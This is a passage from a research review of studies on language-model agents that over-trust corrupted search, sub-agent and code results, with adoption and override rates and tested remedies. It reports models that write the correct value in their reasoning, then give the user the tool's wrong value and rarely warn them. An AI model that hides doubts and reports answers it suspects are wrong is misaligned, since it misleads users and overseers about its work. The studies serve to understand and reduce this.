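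In the high-homophily group, the classifier was right on 71% of papers, the agent with neighbour labels on 81% and the oracle on 93%. Using the agent with neighbour labels for the whole group would close 10 points of the 22-point gap between the classifier and the oracle, without any judgement about individual papers. This agent is usually right because most neighbours in the group share the paper's class. The other 12 points come from papers that this agent got wrong and another agent got right, so gaining them requires choosing an agent for each paper.

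Wang and Vemuri write that the agent left better alternatives "available and unused". This is true of the agent's own reading of each paper, which was right 42% of the time in this group, but not of the neighbours' labels, because the agent with the classifier had no tool for looking them up. Part of the gap is therefore due to the missing tool rather than to the agent's trust in the classifier.

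Luck can widen the gap further. The models chose their words with some randomness, so a second run could produce different answers, and the oracle is counted as right whenever any model's answer is right, even by chance. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) gives the arithmetic for choosing among language models. Suppose two models independently answer a question correctly with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. A chooser that must commit to one model in advance is right with at most the larger probability, while the oracle is right with probability 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). If both probabilities are 50%, the oracle scores 75% and the best possible chooser scores 50%.

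At high homophily, the gap grew from 12 points with the 3-billion-parameter model to 22 with the 7-billion-parameter model, and did so in all five runs. The larger model made better use of neighbours' labels and the abstract, while the agent with the classifier stayed at the classifier's level. In the middle-homophily group the gap was 18 points at both sizes, and in the low-homophily group the rise from 9 to 12 points was within the noise.

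### Gates that decide when to trust the classifier

A gate is a rule that decides, item by item, which source to use. Machine-learning researchers study the general problem as "learning to defer", usually assuming that a system that asks an expert adopts the answer unchanged. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes asking an expert from adopting its answer. For example, if a weather model always forecasts too high, a system can learn to subtract the error and still benefit from the forecast.

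Wang and Vemuri built their gates outside the agent. The simplest gate used purity, a measure of how much a paper's labelled neighbours agree with one another. When purity was above 0.4, the gate used the answer based on neighbour labels; otherwise it used the classifier-based answer. This raised accuracy from 71% to 83% in the high-homophily group, but lowered it from 44% to 41% in the middle group and from 29% to 18% in the low group. Average accuracy fell from 48.1% to 47.5%.

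The losses arise because purity measures how far a paper's neighbours share a label with each other, while homophily measures how far they share the paper's own label. If nine of a paper's ten neighbours are about machine learning, purity is high even if the paper itself is about databases. The gate then uses the neighbours' labels even though most of them are wrong for that paper.

The lack of an overall gain also depends on giving the three groups equal weight. If half of all papers had high homophily and the rest were split evenly between the other two groups, the same gate would gain about 2.5 points.

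Wang and Vemuri also trained a gate on four features: purity, the classifier's confidence, the number of neighbours, and disagreement among neighbours. It scored 49.6%, no better than a retuned purity gate at 49.9%, while the oracle scored 65.6%. Small tests can easily overstate a gate's benefit; on the first run alone, the original purity gate had seemed to gain 7 points.

### How much the four features can reveal

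A poor result could mean that the gates were badly designed or that the features contain too little information. To find out which, Wang and Vemuri took each paper, found the 31 papers from the other four runs with the most similar features, and used whichever source had done best on those. This policy scored 53.7%, and a coarser version that grouped papers into cells scored 50.8%. Shuffling the features lowered these scores to 46.9% and 47.2%, so the features carry some information. The two policies recovered 5.6 and 2.7 of the 17.5 points between the agent with the classifier and the oracle.

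These figures don't establish a ceiling on what any gate could get from the four features, though Wang and Vemuri treat them as one. A policy that scores 53.7% proves only that this score is possible, and a better method or more than 750 papers might yield a higher one. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) argues that, when choosing among language models, an oracle gap doesn't prove that any rule could find the right source in advance, nor does the failure of some rules prove that all would fail. The 53.7% policy is itself a gate and beat the agent by 5.6 points, so "no overall gain" is true only of the simpler gates.

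Still, other researchers have found similar limits. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compares 21 methods for choosing which language model should answer a question. Many reached about the same accuracy, far below the oracle's, and more training data, larger encoders and end-to-end fine-tuning added only 1.24 points on average. Loveland and colleagues studied the reverse case, training a gate to decide when a graph network should query a language model. The gate gained up to 13% on papers and other items with low homophily but at most 0.9% overall.

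Wang and Vemuri repeated the main test on WikiCS, a collection of 11,700 Wikipedia articles about computer science in ten classes. The 7-billion-parameter model again gave the classifier's answer 96% to 100% of the time. The oracle gap was now largest at low homophily, at 23 points, and was only 3 points at high homophily. Neighbour labels were more accurate than the classifier in the low-homophily group (38% against 25%) and less accurate in the high-homophily group (85% against 96%), the reverse of the pattern on the arXiv papers. A gate tuned on one collection could therefore make results worse on the other. The four features recovered only 12% to 14% of the oracle gap on WikiCS.

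### Gates with better information

A gate can work when it has a more informative signal. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied models that write and run code to solve mathematics problems. These models made the opposite mistake, often keeping their own wrong reasoning when the code had produced the right answer. The gate computes the geometric mean of the model's highest predicted probability at each token of the code, which a few very uncertain tokens lower sharply. If the mean is above a threshold, the software prompts the model to accept the code's result. If it is below, the software prompts the model to rethink the problem. Across eight models, this raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points.

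Hesitant code often results from muddled reasoning, so the signal can help detect errors that the model itself put into the tool. Wang and Vemuri's agent supplied no input of its own when it asked for a prediction, so its call contained no such signal. *ToolGate* (2026) instead places the gate before the call, where it can keep an unhelpful result out of the model's context.

In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave models information that Wang and Vemuri's agent lacked, namely the rules governing a partner's reliability and the cost of each check or mistake. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 96.9% of the 324 scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 62.3%. Sonnet 5 tended to check too much, paying for a test in 29 of the 32 cases where it cost more than it was worth.

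## Fourteen models with corrupted search, sub-agents and code

Copying was mostly a sensible policy for Wang and Vemuri's agent. Yang and colleagues at Seoul National University tested 14 models in conditions where copying was harder to justify, because the models could call a tool many times and reason about the results. The researchers also recorded what each model answered without the tool.

Four of the models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. Four came from Google (two Gemini and two Gemma models) and four from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and the open models GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B). The other two were DeepSeek V4-Flash and Muse Glimmer. Each model ran every test three times.

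### How the researchers corrupted each tool

The search questions came from FreshQA, which labels questions by how quickly their answers change. Of the 418 questions, 147 had answers that never change, 127 had slow-changing answers and 144 had fast-changing ones. The models wrote their own queries and received up to five results per search. Another model rewrote the results to support a wrong answer chosen in advance before the tested models saw them.

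There were three kinds of wrong answer. A plausible one was once true or easy to confuse with the truth, like Olaf Scholz as the current German chancellor. An unrelated one was the correct answer to a different question, like "11". An invented one was a made-up name, such as "Teslan Fengrave", or an absurd number, such as the year 54543 in place of 1971. The rewriting also removed the correct answer from every search result and its web address, so searching again could not uncover it.

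In the sub-agent task, the user asked for summaries of three named documents. The model could send each title to a sub-agent, which returned a five-sentence summary but not the document. The 45 documents were 15 famous papers published before the models' training data ended, 15 papers published after that, and 15 nineteenth-century novels. One corruption replaced a main claim with a false one. For example, in the corrupted summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer design, the Transformer used convolution instead of attention. The other corruption kept all the true claims and added a false one.

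The code task had 300 one-step calculations, 50 each of addition, multiplication, division, remainders, logarithms and powers. The model wrote a Python program, and the software ran it and then altered every number in the output:

*o′* = *s* × *o* × *r* or *o′* = *s* × *o* ÷ *r*, where *r* = 1 + *p*/100

Here *o* is the correct output, *s* is +1 or −1, and *p* sets the size of the error, from 1 to 100 for small errors and from 101 to 10,000 for large ones. One problem was to find the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, which is 7.047. With *p* = 50, the model would see 10.570 or 4.698, or one of these with a minus sign. It could rule out all four by working out that 2.5 to the seventh power is about 610, so the answer must be slightly above 7. Many errors were harder to spot, since *p* was below 10 in about half of the small-error problems.

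Running the program again gave the same wrong number, because the factor stayed fixed for each problem. But the corruption changed only numbers, so a program that tested a candidate answer and printed "True" or "False" would have returned an uncorrupted result.

A judge model graded the search answers, counting an adoption only if the model settled on the wrong value. It matched the majority of three human graders on 197 of 200 sampled runs, and all three errors were missed adoptions. Summaries were harder to grade. The human graders gave three different labels to 29 of 155 sampled summaries, and the judge agreed with their majority on 94.4% of the rest. A simple numerical rule graded the code answers. The code rates count every scheduled run, including runs with no final answer, so they may slightly understate adoption among models that saw a wrong number.

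### Adoption and override rates

| Mean of 14 models (%) | Correct without tool | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, plausible answer | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Search, unrelated answer | 54.7 | 12.6 | 6.6 |
| Search, invented answer | 54.7 | 36.9 | 26.8 |
| Sub-agent, claim replaced | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Sub-agent, claim added | 28.8 | 27.3 | 19.9 |
| Code, small error | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |
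| Code, large error | 85.3 | 24.5 | 22.7 |

No model resisted errors from all three tools. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest adoption rate for plausible search errors, at 41.1%. Muse Glimmer adopted only 4.9% of the small code errors but 67.7% of the plausible search errors.

The models rejected most answers of the wrong type. They accepted invented answers about three times as often as unrelated ones, possibly because an invented name fits a question about a person. But they still accepted unrelated answers 12.6% of the time, so about one time in eight a model gave an answer like "11" to a question like the one about the chancellor.

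Summaries omit some claims even when they are correct, which makes the sub-agent's 40.1% look milder than the 68.0% for search. Six of the models also received correct summaries, and they included the true headline claim only 68.1% of the time, compared with 39.0% for the false one. A false claim was therefore more than half as likely as a true one to reach the user. The override rate for this tool is also less certain than the others (95% confidence interval 14.9% to 40.7%), because the models could state the key claim unaided for few of the documents.

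The override rates are the stronger evidence of overreliance. Without searching, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth. After reading corrupted search results, several answered Albert II, a monkey that had reached space earlier but did not orbit. New information could not have changed this answer, so the models had no reason to prefer the search results for being more recent.

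OpenAI's models had the widest gap between what they could calculate and what they reported. The four models solved 85.2% to 93.6% of the calculations without a tool. With the corrupted executor, they gave the wrong number on 49.1% to 60.2% of the problems they could solve. GPT-OSS-120B repeated all the small-error logarithms. The correct logarithms in the set were all positive and about half of the corrupted ones were negative, so it could have rejected the negative ones by their sign alone.

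This is partly because the prompt told models with the code executor to use it to solve the problem, whereas the search prompt only mentioned that a search tool was available. Models also don't always favour code over their own reasoning. Xu and colleagues audited more than 32,000 cases in which models used code on mathematics problems. In 40% to 60% of the cases with wrong answers, the model's reasoning contradicted the code's result, and in over half of these conflicts the model kept its own reasoning. Those models were working through longer problems and had their own reasoning to compare with the result, whereas a model that uses code to compute a single logarithm may have no answer of its own.

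### Larger commercial models on search

Yang and colleagues ran the plausible search errors on four more models, using 90 of the questions:

| | Correct without search (%) | Adoption (%) | Override (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3 | 52.0 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.9 | 59.3 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6 | 49.2 | 40.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.0 | 48.9 | 34.9 |

These rates are below the averages for the first 14 models, but not below Gemini 3.7 Flash's. The samples are too small to rank the four. Claude Sonnet 5 saw the wrong value on only 60% of the questions, and the confidence interval for its override rate runs from 13.6% to 54.5%. The researchers also ran each question only once without search, so some answers counted as overridden may have been lucky guesses.

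### Size, reasoning and subject matter

The larger models in this study usually deferred less. Five pairs of models differ mainly in size, which gives 15 comparisons across the three tools. In 13 of them, the larger model adopted plausible or small errors less often. The biggest difference was between the two Gemma models with the sub-agent, where the larger adopted 22.5% of these errors and the smaller adopted 61.4%. With code, the two were almost equal. Wang and Vemuri concluded that stronger models defer more, but the results do not directly contradict each other, because their larger models copied a tool that was much more accurate than the models themselves.

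Reasoning before answering also reduced adoption. Qwen3 comes in versions that write out their reasoning ("thinking" versions) and versions that do not:

| Adoption (%) | Search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 75.7 | 38.6 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 57.7 | 35.5 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 81.9 | 42.2 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 63.1 | 32.5 | 39.4 |

However, thinking did not lower the override rate with the sub-agent for either model size, and it did not help Qwen3-30B with large code errors. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* compared reasoning and plain versions in three other matched pairs of models. The reasoning versions treated a faulty tool result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often and recovered at about the same rate. Three of the four faults in that study produced an explicit error message,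 so it mostly measured a different skill from spotting a false fact.

Models deferred more on subjects they were less likely to know, as they would under a sensible policy. Search adoption rose from 59.7% for facts that never change to 76.6% for fast-changing ones, and sub-agent adoption rose from 24.0% for the older papers to 55.4% for the newest. But when a model already knew the answer, the search override rate was nearly the same for all three kinds of fact, between 53.6% and 56.1%.

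In arithmetic, the rate at which models repeated small errors ranged from 13.0% for addition to 57.1% for logarithms. Models repeated 56.3% of wrong results that kept the correct sign, but only 14.7% of those that reversed it. The correct answers to the power problems were all positive, and eight of the 14 models repeated between 45% and 50% of the corrupted results there. A model that rejected every negative result and repeated every positive one would have a similar rate, so many models may have checked little more than the sign on these problems.

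### Longer tasks and combined tools

Single facts and one-step sums are simpler than most real work, so Yang and colleagues added three harder tasks. One had 60 questions that required linking two to four facts. On these, three models adopted 58.9% of wrong search results and overrode 47.3% of their own correct answers. Another had 871 school-style word problems with large numbers, on which seven models adopted 21.5% of wrong code outputs. The two Gemma models adopted 2% or less, while the OpenAI and DeepSeek models adopted between 17.5% and 36.4%.

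The highest rate came from sub-agent reports on long texts. Seven models answered multiple-choice questions about texts they could not see. A sub-agent with access to the text supplied a report of eight to ten sentences, and the researchers changed one decisive sentence to support a wrong option. The models chose that option 94.7% of the time, and the override rate was 91.9%.

The first figure is mostly what a sensible reader would produce, since the report was the model's only evidence about a text it had not seen, and the models scored 99.2% when the reports were correct. The override rate is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model could count as knowing an answer it had guessed. The models averaged 40.3% without a report, and guessing among four options gives 25%. A model that guessed afresh each time would get at least two of three attempts right, enough to count as knowing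 the answer, on about 16% of questions. The result does show that one false sentence from a sub-agent almost always reaches the user when the main model cannot read the source.

In another test, six models had to find a literary fact, look up a matching number in a table, and use that number in a calculation. They used search or a sub-agent for the fact and code for the calculation. They solved more than 98% of the 54 problems when the tools returned correct results. Accuracy fell to 19.8% with search and code and 26.2% with the sub-agent and code when both tools were corrupted.

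Models adopted 62.6% of the wrong facts from search and 52.7% of the wrong calculations that followed. If these errors were independent, a model would avoid both on about 18% of problems (0.374 × 0.473), which is close to the accuracy the models achieved. The accuracy figures include some runs in which a model skipped a tool. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, received both wrong results in only about a fifth of its runs.

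### The same content from a user

Yang and colleagues tested whether models defer to a tool because of what it returned or because it was a tool. They gave six models the same kinds of wrong content in three ways: as a tool's return, as something the user had found, and as text under the heading "Context".

| Adoption / override (%) | Search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool return | 75.4 / 66.7 | 39.0 / 26.0 | 40.2 / 39.4 |
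| Supplied by user | 77.4 / 71.1 | 36.7 / 25.6 | 1.8 / 0.2 |
| Under "Context" | 82.7 / 78.9 | 37.4 / 27.1 | 3.8 / 1.5 |

Models were no more likely to repeat wrong information when it came from search or a sub-agent than when it came from the user. They were far more likely to repeat it when it came from code. GPT-5.4 nano repeated 60.4% of the wrong numbers its own program seemed to produce and 1.0% of those that came from the user.

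When the user supplied a correct number, the models' accuracy was roughly 97%, about 3 points below the 99.8% they reached with a working code tool. The same six models averaged about 86% without help. They therefore seem to have used correct numbers from the user and rejected nearly all wrong ones, which is close to the selective reliance developers want. This makes it hard to attribute the 40.2% to weak arithmetic.

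Yang and colleagues caution that the three versions also differed in whether the model had a tool and in how the exchange unfolded, so the gap can't be attributed to the word "tool" alone. In the search test, for example, the models wrote their own queries in the tool version but read a fixed set of results in the other two. The instructions may matter even more for code. In their standard prompts, the researchers told models without a code tool to solve the problem themselves and told models with the tool to use it. If they used the no-tool prompt when the user supplied the numbers, that instruction alone could account for much of the difference.

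*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) shows that the answer can depend heavily on what the tool result is compared with. Claude Opus 5 had to report an item's colour code or abstain, and the only code in the conversation was wrong. The model adopted that code in 7 of 24 trials when it appeared in a tool result, and in none of 24 when it appeared in an earlier message attributed to the model itself. In the next study, the user announced two records in advance, one from a tool and one in plain text. Opus 5 then adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool result, and in 60 of 60 when it was in the plain text.

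The model therefore didn't need a tool result to adopt the code in that task. Bronder lists several other possible causes of the first gap, including where the tool result appeared in the conversation and that it fulfilled an instruction to retrieve a record. The model also had no evidence that the code was wrong, so it may have adopted it simply because it was following the task.

### Noticing a conflict and staying silent

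Most models called their tools more often when the results were wrong, and nearly all did so with code. This suggests that they had detected a problem, but the extra calls did not correct it, partly because the corruption was consistent. A model that reran its program got the same wrong number, which it could easily treat as confirmation.

The models' reasoning gives more direct evidence. For runs in which a model had adopted a plausible or small error, Yang and colleagues had a judge model read the reasoning that came before the final answer. The table shows how often that reasoning contained doubts about the tool's result and how often it contained the correct value.

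| Among adopting runs (%) | Code: conflict | Code: correct value | Search: conflict | Search: correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 87.9 | 73.0 | 49.9 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.0 | 64.2 | 59.3 | 28.5 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 13.8 | 0.4 | 9.4 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 4.1 | 0.8 | 14.6 | 8.4 |

In most of the code runs where the two Qwen models reported the wrong number, they had already written down the correct one, so they often failed after detecting the error. The figures for the OpenAI models are much lower, but they come from OpenAI's summaries of the reasoning, which can omit a passing doubt. Gemini also provides only summaries, and few of its runs had one. In the 43 search runs where Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's reasoning was readable, the model mentioned a conflict in 27 and warned the user in none.

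These percentages somewhat overstate how often the models clearly detected the error, because the label for a conflict also covered complaints about rounding or formatting, and a correct value counted even if the model mentioned it only to dismiss it. The analysis also covers only runs that ended in adoption, so it can't show how often a model that voiced a doubt went on to reject the result. Still, the model had written the correct value just before giving an answer that did not use it.

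Users rarely learned about these doubts. Across search and code, 1,085 of the 25,659 answers that adopted a wrong value (4.2%) included a warning. Most of these warnings came from Muse Glimmer, which warned users in 53.3% of the search runs where it adopted a wrong value. Without Muse Glimmer, the overall rate was 1.5%. Qwen3-235B's thinking version questioned the code result in 96.0% of the runs in the table above where it adopted a wrong value, but warned the user in 6.9%.

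### Prompts to compare, verify or disclose

If models often notice errors, an instruction about what to do next might help. Yang and colleagues also retrained some models and altered their internal activations, with limited or uneven benefits, but prompts are the remedy an ordinary developer can try first. They added one of three instructions:

- **Compare:** check the result against what the model already knows and the constraints of the task.
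- **Verify:** if the result conflicts with either of these, make one substantially different follow-up check.
- **Disclose:** if the evidence is inconsistent, tell the user about the competing claims and explain the choice.

Each cell in the table gives the mean accuracy of six models with correct returns, then their adoption rate with corrupted ones.

| Clean accuracy / adoption (%) | No added instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
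|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 94.2 / 75.4 | 90.9 / 67.6 | 94.2 / 70.0 | 93.3 / 72.0 |
| Sub-agent | 68.1 / 39.0 | 63.7 / 29.3 | 69.9 / 35.2 | 66.4 / 38.0 |
| Code | 99.8 / 40.2 | 100.0 / 31.2 | 99.9 / 30.4 | 99.9 / 38.6 |

The verify prompt has the best overall balance because it lowered adoption of errors with every tool, with almost no loss of correct results. The gains are modest, as models given this prompt still adopted 70.0% of plausible search errors.

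The averages hide large differences between models. In search, almost all the clean accuracy lost with the compare prompt came from Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, while the other five models barely changed. With this prompt, which instructs models to think critically about search results, Qwen3-30B encountered the wrong value on only 204 of 418 questions (49%), down from about 90%, apparently because it had begun to answer many questions without searching.

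Part of the apparent benefit also arises because the prompts change which questions are counted. With the compare prompt, GPT-5.4 mini's rate of adopting wrong values from search fell from 72.0% to 56.1% overall, but only from 70.2% to 67.1% on the 316 questions where it saw the wrong value both with and without the prompt. The prompt also led it to search on 85 more questions, where it rarely adopted the wrong answer, and this lowered the overall rate. Counting only matched questions reduces the average benefit in search from 7.8 points to 5.3 for the compare prompt and from 5.4 to 4.0 for the verify prompt.

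With code, the verify prompt lowered GPT-5.4 nano's adoption by 29.1 points and GPT-5.4 mini's by 7.4. The compare prompt lowered nano's by only 7.1 points but mini's by 25.1. With the sub-agent, the verify prompt may even have raised Qwen3-30B's adoption, from 42.2% to 49.1%. A developer would therefore have to test the prompts on the model in use.

The compare prompt helped most when models had relevant knowledge of their own. For summaries of novels, it cut adoption from 33.0% to 11.4%, but it also lowered accuracy when the summaries were correct, from 60.0% to 49.5%. For summaries of papers newer than the training data, adoption fell only from 58.2% to 54.1%.

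The search test was also a harsh test of the verify prompt, because every follow-up search returned the same wrong answer. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) studied data-analysis agents that could go back to an intact source table. A second attempt improved their answers without any instruction to verify when only the first result was wrong, but when later results could also be wrong, agents still adopted wrong answers after checking. Verification depends on what the second look can find. At the favourable extreme, Claude Opus 5 had a separate, reliable checking tool in Bronder's study, called it in all 144 conversations and never adopted the wrong code.

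Other evidence on instructions to check is discouraging. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 detected faults no more often when an added line asked them to check each tool result. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) examined models whose earlier conclusion was contradicted by newer evidence. Reasoning afresh corrected the conclusion far more reliably than an instruction to verify it. This finding may be relevant to the Qwen models, which had often written down the right number before settling on the wrong one.

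### Labels on search results

Yang and colleagues also labelled wrong search results with a source (Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X) or a reliability rating, and told the models to consider the label. The choice of source made little difference, with mean adoption at 72.4% for results labelled Wikipedia and 71.1% for those labelled X, compared with 75.4% for unlabelled results.

A "Low" reliability label reduced adoption, but the models still repeated 70.3% of the wrong answers, compared with 74.9% under a "High" label. All six models adopted fewer wrong answers with "Low" than with "High", so the label did have an effect. Numerical scores worked less well, and no label had a statistically reliable effect unless the models were instructed to consider it. Some of the benefit probably came from the instruction itself, because GPT-OSS-20B's adoption fell by 7 to 15 points with every label, including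 "High".

Much blunter signals can work better on some models. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Selvendran, 2026) replaced the search results with a one-sentence refusal when the index held no answer. Two Qwen3 models then declined to answer 97% of the time on average, up from 23%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 57% of the time, up from 28%. A soft warning did not help. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory despite the refusal.

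Yang and colleagues attached the reliability labels only to wrong results, so it is unknown how much the labels discourage models from using correct ones. Bronder's small experiment suggests that the effect could be large. In one version, the tool result included ten extra fields, one of which marked the record as unchecked. Claude Opus 5 adopted wrong codes about as often as before, in 15 of 24 trials instead of 14. When the record was correct, the model used it in only 3 of 12 trials, down from 11.

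## Agents that receive one wrong result or many

Yang and colleagues' corrupted tools never returned a correct answer, however often a model called them. Many real faults are temporary or affect only one of several sources, so an agent that gets a wrong result can often still find the right one. Agents manage this anywhere from never to always, depending on the experiment.

### A misleading tool compared with no tool

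*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a misleading tool can be worse than no tool. Agents had the same instructions, actions and eight-step limit in every run, and only the tool's response changed. It gave them the right evidence, misleading evidence or no evidence. Differences in prompt wording therefore can't explain a gap in accuracy between these conditions, whereas they could explain part of the gap that Yang and colleagues found, because that study measured unaided accuracy with a different prompt.

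The main test used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. The F1 score measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, on a scale up to 100. In a second test, FEVER, agents judged whether a claim was true. In a small third test, an agent worked on school mathematics problems with a calculator whose whole-number results were off by about 10%.

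| Score | Right evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 | 73% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 93% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 23% |
| FEVER, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 | 39% |
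| Calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 45% |

Misleading evidence was worse than no evidence in every row. The last column follows from the other three. If a share *q* of questions gets only misleading evidence, the agent's average score is (1 − *q*)*C* + *qM*, where *C* is its score with the right evidence and *M* its score with misleading evidence. This equals *N*, the score with no evidence, when *q* = (*C* − *N*) / (*C* − *M*). For Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA that is 22.5 / 40.1, or 56%. GPT-4o knows more, so it gains less from a good search tool and loses more to a bad one, and it would be better off without the tool once about a fifth of questions went wrong. (The GPT-4o figures come from 100 questions and the other HotpotQA figures from 300.)

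An agent that gets no evidence has a clear reason to answer from its training. Misleading evidence looks like a normal search result, so the agent has less reason to do this and may keep searching. With misleading evidence, GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps, so some of its runs probably ended before it reached an answer. Guessing among FEVER's three labels would score about 33%, far above the agents' scores of 11.0% and 3.1%, so many agents probably gave no verdict or said they lacked the information. The low scores therefore don't measure how often agents adopted the misleading evidence.

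The misleading evidence in HotpotQA consisted of paragraphs from other pages supplied with the same question. These paragraphs were irrelevant but did not state a false answer, whereas Yang and colleagues' rewritten results did. Zhang and colleagues checked whether a weak search tool or obviously irrelevant text explained the result. A search tool that always found the right pages raised Qwen2.5-7B's score with good evidence to 54.9 but left its score with misleading evidence at 4.8. When the search returned only distractors, which are pages on related topics that don't contain the answer, the model scored 9.5, still less than half its score with no evidence.

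The result changed when only the first search returned a distractor and later searches worked normally. Qwen2.5-7B then scored 39.1, 5.7 points below its score with good evidence throughout. Zhang and colleagues had also found that simple features of the first step, such as the overlap between the question and the title of the returned page, predicted fairly well which runs would fail. When later searches worked, these features predicted failure barely better than chance.

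In another of their tests, corrupting only the first search result accounted for a large share of the total damage to Qwen2.5-7B's performance, even though the later searches were again correct. This fits poorly with the recovery described above. GPT-4o was much more robust to a single bad result.

### When rejecting a result helps

An agent that rejects a result is left with its fallback, so the table above also shows how much rejection helps or hurts. On HotpotQA, when Qwen2.5-7B rejects all the evidence on a question, it gains 17.6 points if the evidence was misleading and loses 22.5 if it was right. GPT-4o gains 49.9 points in the first case and loses 13.1 in the second. Llama gains only 2.8 points and loses 36.2, because it can answer almost nothing on its own. It would have to reject misleading evidence on about 13 questions to make up for rejecting good evidence on one.

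*When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about individual answers. Tool results helped when the model's belief was weak, but they also overrode correct answers that the model strongly favored. The harm was concentrated in cases where the model's support for its own answer exceeded the support it could expect from the tool.

Zhang and colleagues tried two simple repairs on HotpotQA, with 30%, 50% or 70% of results corrupted. One was a warning in the prompt that the tool might be unreliable. The other was a program that ran each search twice and gave the agent a result only if the two results had enough words in common. Otherwise it sent the agent a message that the search had found nothing.

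| Change in F1 | 30% corrupted | 50% corrupted | 70% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, warning | +4.9 | +2.9 | +5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, repeated search | +0.5 | +3.6 | +5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, warning | +3.2 | +4.6 | +1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, repeated search | −1.7 | −3.3 | −4.8 |

In the Qwen runs, the program never let a corrupted result through, yet the gains were small. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the weak fallback, but the program also discarded many correct results. When 30%, 50% and 70% of results are corrupted, two independent searches are both correct 49%, 25% and 9% of the time. The program passed 51%, 23% and 8% of results, close to those rates. At 70% corruption, it discarded nearly three-quarters of the correct results along with all the wrong ones.

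A comparison within one model gives better evidence for the role of the fallback. Qwen2.5-7B answered 72 of the questions from memory on at least two of three attempts. Repeated searching raised its success rate on these questions by 1.4, 20.8 and 27.8 points at the three corruption levels. On the 220 questions it never answered from memory, its success rate fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points, which could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern directional because it did not consistently meet the statistical threshold they set in advance.

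Training a model to reject wrong results would have the same limit. On questions where the model has no fallback and no other source, rejecting a wrong result can at best lead it to say it doesn't know instead of giving a wrong answer.

### Recovery from a single wrong result

Agents can also recover by finding new evidence. Leaving aside what the agent already knows, the chance of this is a product of three probabilities:

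P(recovery) = P(looks again) × P(finds correct evidence, if it looks) × P(uses it, if it finds it)

The middle term was zero in Yang and colleagues' search test but much higher in *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study of belief revision presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The researchers took runs in which an agent had answered a HotpotQA question correctly, replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue with working tools. They did this 3,175 times, with three models and six kinds of replacement.

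In 87.5% of the judged runs, the agent still reached the correct answer. GPT-4.1 recovered 94% to 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 71% to 78%. These rates are probably somewhat high, because runs that had already succeeded tend to involve easier questions, including some the model could answer from memory.

In most successful runs, the agent gave the right answer without acknowledging that earlier evidence had been wrong. These runs made up 54.8% of all judged runs and about 63% of the successful ones. Agents often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant evidence but usually did not notice fluent wrong evidence. Many may therefore have recovered by relying on later correct results, without detecting an error. The user then gets a right answer, but nobody learns that the tool is faulty.

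An agent can also have good evidence before it calls a tool. *ToolGate* examined agents that use tools to answer questions about images. In 309 cases, the agent had the right answer before the call and the tool's output was wrong. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of these cases (13.9%). It could still check the tool's output against the image, whereas an agent that asks a search engine about current events can only check the result against its memory.

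### Checking the same source twice

In ToxicBench, Tao and Yin's test of data-analysis agents, an agent answers questions about small tables while a program alters what the tool returns. The original table stays intact, so the agent can check the result against it. If Store B had the highest revenue, $450,000, the agent might see that amount next to Store A. The amount is plausible, so the agent has to go back to the rows to catch the error.

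The main set has 118 tasks. In 58 the program corrupts a number or a ranking, and in 60 it corrupts a label, the meaning of a column or a piece of retrieved evidence. Tao and Yin ran an OpenAI model in three agent frameworks. Its success rate was 92% to 99% with correct results and 59% to 67% when the program corrupted a result, a fall of 26 to 39 points. Excluding the 14% to 26% of runs in which the agent never received a corrupted result would make the fall larger.

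They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a second chance in three different ways:

| Method | Success with one corrupted result |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% |
| Two separate attempts, keeping the second answer | 100% |
| Second attempt checks the first answer | 90% |
| Second attempt checks the first answer, with a checklist for both | 97% |

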